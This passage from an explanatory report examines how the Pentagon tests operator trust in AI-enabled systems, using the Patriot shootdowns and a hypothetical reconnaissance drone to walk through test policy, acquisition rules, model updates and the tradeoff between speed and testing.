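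Tate proposes assurance cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. Each claim is addressed to a named stakeholder and has a required level of confidence. For example, a claim addressed to a company commander might be that trained soldiers follow the illustrative aid on fewer than one in ten missions in woods, with 95 percent confidence. Testers could check this by observing soldiers, without a questionnaire.

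Razin, from the same institute, and Alexander, from the Pentagon's operational test office, reply that trust can be measured and that ignoring it can be deadly. Their main example is the Patriot, an air and missile defense system with an automatic mode that humans supervise. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army and its main contractor praised the system, despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft and its failure to engage a missile that killed 28 US soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army tested the Patriot with a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features the tests had not included.

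In 2003 the Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three allied aircrew. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators had the time and means to work out that the tracks were not missiles and to stop both engagements, but did not because their training had taught them to trust the system when it reported something unusual. Razin and Alexander acknowledge many other contributing factors.

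The case is strong evidence that testers must study operators as well as machines, but weaker evidence that misuse can defeat a sound system, because the Patriot had already mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles. Tate gives a better example of that, in AI systems that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but did not improve detection in clinical practice. His definition of trustworthiness also requires that the people paired with a system will dependably use it correctly, a requirement the Patriot would also fail.

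The two sides therefore differ mainly over whether testers also need to score the operator's attitude. Patriot crews might have scored high on a questionnaire before the war, and officials could easily have taken this as good news. A more revealing test would have shown crews friendly aircraft mislabeled as missiles and counted how many engagements they stopped.

Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with behavioral and physiological measures. A survey can then help explain behavior that testers have observed. Porter and Fealing point out that people may rely on a machine because they are bored or cannot manage the task alone, whatever they think of it. Soldiers who follow the aid in woods because they believe it works there may need better training, while those who follow it because they are overloaded may need a lighter workload or another soldier to help.

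## How does CaTE's work fit Pentagon test policy and acquisition?

Even if a study shows that soldiers follow a detector too readily in woods, CaTE can't order changes to the training, the software or the decision to buy the detector. The officials who can order such changes work under several layers of Pentagon documents, only some of which are binding.

### Binding rules and advice

Directives set policy and assign responsibilities. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explain in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* that instructions and manuals cover what the department requires, while guidebooks cover how practitioners can meet those requirements.

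The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) governs autonomy in weapons. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) is the main rule on operational testing, and *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) covers the master plans and strategies that programs write for their testing. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Programs under the Pentagon's operational test director need the director's approval to depart from that manual.

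Program managers can ignore a guidebook without getting approval. The Department of Defense describes its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems as "not a directive." CaTE's guidebook and data report are also advisory, and they come from research organizations rather than an office that sets test policy. A company has to follow CaTE's advice only if a contract requires it.

Directive 3000.09 may change soon or may already have changed. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, and the January 2023 text stays in force until a new one replaces it. The operational testing documents took effect on December 9, 2024, and may have been amended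 since. Program staff can check the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, for the date of the latest change.

### The test offices and their powers

The research and engineering office, CaTE's sponsor, oversees developmental testing and approves the test strategies for certain large programs. For other programs under its oversight, it analyzes the test data and advises the official who decides whether the program may proceed. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 also makes the office responsible for developmental test standards, new test methods and tester training. CaTE's work on metrics and education closely matches these duties, so the office could turn a CaTE method into a departmental standard.

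The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has stronger powers over individual programs. For autonomous weapons, the director approves operational test plans for major programs and others on an oversight list, and judges whether the testing was rigorous and realistic enough. The services' operational test agencies plan and run the tests, so the Army Test and Evaluation Command would test an Army drone. A small camera drone might never be placed on the oversight list, which would leave most decisions to the Army.

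The director's office also now has fewer people to review the plans. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The order left the director's legal duties in place.

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) writes AI policy and test guidance and provides shared tools, but the AI test manual doesn't give the office power to approve a program's test plan. In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO under the research and engineering office, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. In 2023 Sablon had hoped that the CDAO might take over CaTE's work, a handover that would now take place under a single under secretary.

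### The drone's requirements and contract

The example of a hypothetical drone shows where these rules apply during acquisition. The suggestions about CaTE at each step are analysis and do not describe what any program has done.

*DoD Instruction 5000.89*, the general instruction on testing, calls for developmental testers to begin work while officials are still writing the requirements, so that the key requirements are measurable, testable and achievable. The Department of Defense concedes that testers have often had little part in this stage.

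A tester who joined early could object to a requirement to find 90 percent of vehicles in daylight. The program could then set separate figures for desert and woodland and decide whether vehicles under nets count. The questions that Clemens-Sewall and colleagues wrote for experts in the field would help establish how often the drone will meet each condition. The program could also add a requirement about operators, for example that after training, squads send someone to check at least nine in ten woodland routes that the drone shows as clear.

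How much testers can learn later depends on the contract. Under the AI test manual, test organizations work with the program manager on contract terms that give them access to the developer's training data, models and training methods. Jordan and Sparrow advise that in contracting, "you get what you pay for." If the Army doesn't pay for access to the training data, for example, its testers may never learn that the developer took every picture in summer.

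Programs may also repeat each other's mistakes. In a separate review of AI purchasing, defense officials told GAO they were not prepared to collect lessons learned, because department policy did not require it. Those lessons could include contract terms on data rights and testing.

### Test strategy and developmental testing

The program next writes its test strategy under Manual 5000.100 and the AI test manual. The strategy must include data cards, cards describing each model's abilities and limits, performance metrics, a plan for evaluating people and the machine together, and a plan for monitoring the system in service.

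The Department of Defense manual also divides data into four sets. Developers train the model on one and tune it on another. They share a third with the testers, so that both sides score the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. It must share no examples with the other three and must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. For the drone, it might include pictures that the developer has never had, showing trucks in snow and under nets.

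CaTE's data advice could help testers match this test set to the drone's missions. Testers would also have to keep its pictures out of later training, for instance when they report errors to the developer. The manual calls for the set to grow over time, which would partly offset any leak of test pictures into training.

Developmental testing comes next, still under Instruction 5000.89, with the department's February 2025 guidebook as advice. This would be a good time to run a small trust study in a simulator like the one Mezzacappa and colleagues used. If operators treat an empty screen as proof of an empty road, engineers can still change the display to show a warning over woodland. Making the same change after operational testing would cost more and might require new tests.

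### Operational testing

Instruction 5000.98 and the AI test manual govern the operational test. Under the manual, testers must evaluate the detector's accuracy and how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including outside the conditions it was built for. They must also evaluate whether those users notice unexpected behavior and react in time.

Another item on the same list, "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system," is the closest to CaTE's subject. This wording is weaker than calibrated trust, because users can be confident in a system that doesn't warrant it. Suppose that after the drone shows a clear road, a squad drives on without checking in 18 of 20 desert missions and 17 of 20 woodland missions. The squad clearly has confidence in the drone, even though the software misses four in ten vehicles in the woods.

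A tester using CaTE's concept would report the two terrains separately and count the woodland result as a failure of training or design. The manual already allows this, since users who can predict the system's behavior should expect it to miss vehicles under trees. The manual does not prescribe a trust questionnaire, and the soldier questionnaire is weakly validated, which is a good reason to begin with observed behavior.

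The manual focuses on models trained on labeled examples, such as the drone's. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. The general instruction still applies to programs that use these techniques, but they have no procedures for testing for the techniques' particular faults. Jordan and Sparrow said that a second edition of the February 2025 guidebook would cover both techniques, though it would also be advice.

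### Fielding, with and without weapons

Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, so the camera drone needs no review under it. The Army can field the drone once its own officials accept the evidence and the remaining risk. The September 2025 guidebook doesn't quite cover the drone either, because its scope excludes automated tasks on systems that people operate. The guidebook would apply if the drone flew its own missions, and it recommends the directive's principles for all autonomous systems, armed or not.

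If the drone carries a munition but attacks only targets that a soldier has selected, it is a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive's test requirements then apply, but the program normally needs no special approval from senior officials. If the drone can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, the program generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

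Before fielding, the reviewers must verify that tests have shown how the weapon performs against an adaptive enemy, that its interface is clear to trained operators and that training covers its limits. They also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly and that someone will monitor it in service. A test of operators' reliance in each condition would be useful evidence here, and CaTE's guidebook on lethal autonomous weapons could help a program prepare for both reviews. The directive exempts some defensive systems that operators supervise, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

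The case is harder if the unarmed drone sends its detections to software that assigns targets to other weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still apply the directive mainly to drones and munitions, although software that selects targets fits the same definition. It calls for the update to cover such software explicitly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favors a narrower revision, but warns that using the terms loosely can lead to dangerous oversights when the military deploys these systems.

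### Model updates after fielding

Before fielding, the program must decide what will trigger new operational tests. Under the AI test manual, its plans must also state how often developers retrain the model and what testing follows. Test organizations must make it possible to detect changes in the incoming data promptly, and they support ways to restore an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

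For weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate testing of any change made after the initial operational test, to confirm that critical safety features still work. The operational test director can order extra tests for each new operating state, such as a new flight or attack mode. A change in how the system moves between states may require another operational test of the whole weapon. These rules about states suit conventional software better than a retrained detector, which can make entirely different mistakes while a drone's modes stay the same, so testers would have to rely on the broader rule about any change. An autonomous weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

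Neither document sets a number for how much change is too much. A program might limit how often the old and new models can disagree, with a stricter limit for conditions in which a mistake could kill someone.

Testing also needs to cover how updates affect operators' trust. Suppose an update raises a drone's detection rate under trees from 60 to 85 percent but lowers it in the desert from 95 to 85. The average over equal numbers of flights rises from about 78 to 85 percent, so the update looks like a success. But a squad that learned the old pattern will now trust the drone too little in woods and too much in the desert. The manual has a general requirement to re-evaluate suitability after a model update, which could cover this, but it does not list a new check of users' confidence as a separate step. CaTE's view of calibration as a continuing process would be most useful after such updates.

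The binding documents and the main advisory ones differ on trust and retesting. The last row covers four test frameworks that the CDAO published in May 2024, for models, human systems integration, systems integration and operational testing. CDAO (2024) described them as a first step towards more detailed guidance.

| Document | Standing | Operator trust | Changes after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
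| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding for weapons | Operators must understand the system's limits and be able to exercise appropriate judgment | Test changes to protect critical safety features, and repeat the senior review after substantial ones |
| Manual 5000.101 (2024) | Binding for operational and live fire testing | Testers evaluate users' confidence, predictions and reactions | The program sets triggers for new tests and monitors for drift |
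| Autonomous systems guidebook (2025) | Advisory | Evidence of trustworthiness provides a baseline for trust, but measures of human-machine teaming are immature | Testing continues after the military accepts the system |
| CDAO frameworks (2024) | Advisory | Testers should understand users' trust and manage their mental workload | Testers should address drift monitoring |

The binding manual therefore requires testers to look at confidence, but the department's guidebook describes the available measures as incomplete. A validated method from CaTE would fill a gap that programs already face.

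### The priority on speed

Pentagon AI policy has changed since CaTE began. In January 2026 the department issued an AI strategy that put speed first. According to GAO, the strategy set new timelines for AI development, called for an "AI first" force and directed the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect missions. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment."

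In November 2025, Hegseth announced that a "Warfighting Acquisition System" built around speed would replace the Defense Acquisition System. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had created a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems. In September 2026, he announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) described as a response to an acquisition system that can't keep up with technology. These changes could increase demand for CaTE's methods or leave programs less time to use them.

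The June 2026 memorandum calls for both faster adoption and "rigorous" testing. It gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard test methods for AI in national security. The department was to work through the director of the National Security Agency, although CaTE had also set out to develop test standards. If the new methods cover security and reliability but not operators, CaTE's work on trust could complement them.

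Guidance has had limited reach so far. For an October 2026 report on how the department carries out "Responsible AI," its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the department's several hundred AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is one purpose of testing. But four said their requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

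Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are clearer. The division that helps projects apply the tenets was authorized to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026, and GAO thought further hiring was unlikely. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the memo was not a department instruction. If the department has trouble getting its own guidance to projects, an outside center will probably have trouble getting its advice to them too.

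GAO recommended that the CDAO define roles and meeting schedules for the forum that handles these issues and address the staff shortage. The department agreed but had done neither by October 22.

### How much testing before fielding?

Extra testing delays the help that an imperfect system could give soldiers. If a squad would spot half the vehicles in a wood without the drone, a detector that finds 60 percent may help, as long as the soldiers keep looking for themselves. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," because Russia is already fielding autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from each engagement. Some test rules may also be stricter than they need to be. CNAS (2025) recommended that the department adapt its test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, since a failed test of an uncrewed system poses a different risk to human life than a failed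 test of a crewed one.

Poor testing also causes delays. The department's 2022 responsible AI strategy is based on the idea that evidence of safety overcomes hesitation and speeds adoption. A squad that sees its new drone miss an obvious truck may stop using it altogether, even in the desert, where it works well. It is worse when operators keep trusting a system they should not, as happened in the Patriot shootdowns.

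Even CSIS, which wants faster adoption, calls for mature evaluation and for experiments in military-controlled exercises. Directive 3000.09 likewise aims for acceptable risk and states that minimizing failures does not mean never attacking. The practical disagreement is over what testers must establish before fielding a system and what they can establish afterwards.

One way to reduce the initial testing is to field a system in stages. For the drone version that labels five vehicle types, requiring 300 trials without a failure in every combination of conditions would take 54,000 trials. If the Army first approved it only for clear daylight in the desert, the same standard would take 1,500. Testers could add other conditions as evidence came in.

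This saves time only if soldiers respect the limits. A squad that relies on the drone in the desert will be tempted to use it at the edge of a wood, especially when the soldiers are tired or under fire. The Army would need to test whether trained squads stop relying on the drone there and keep checking after fielding, which takes staff and data from the field.
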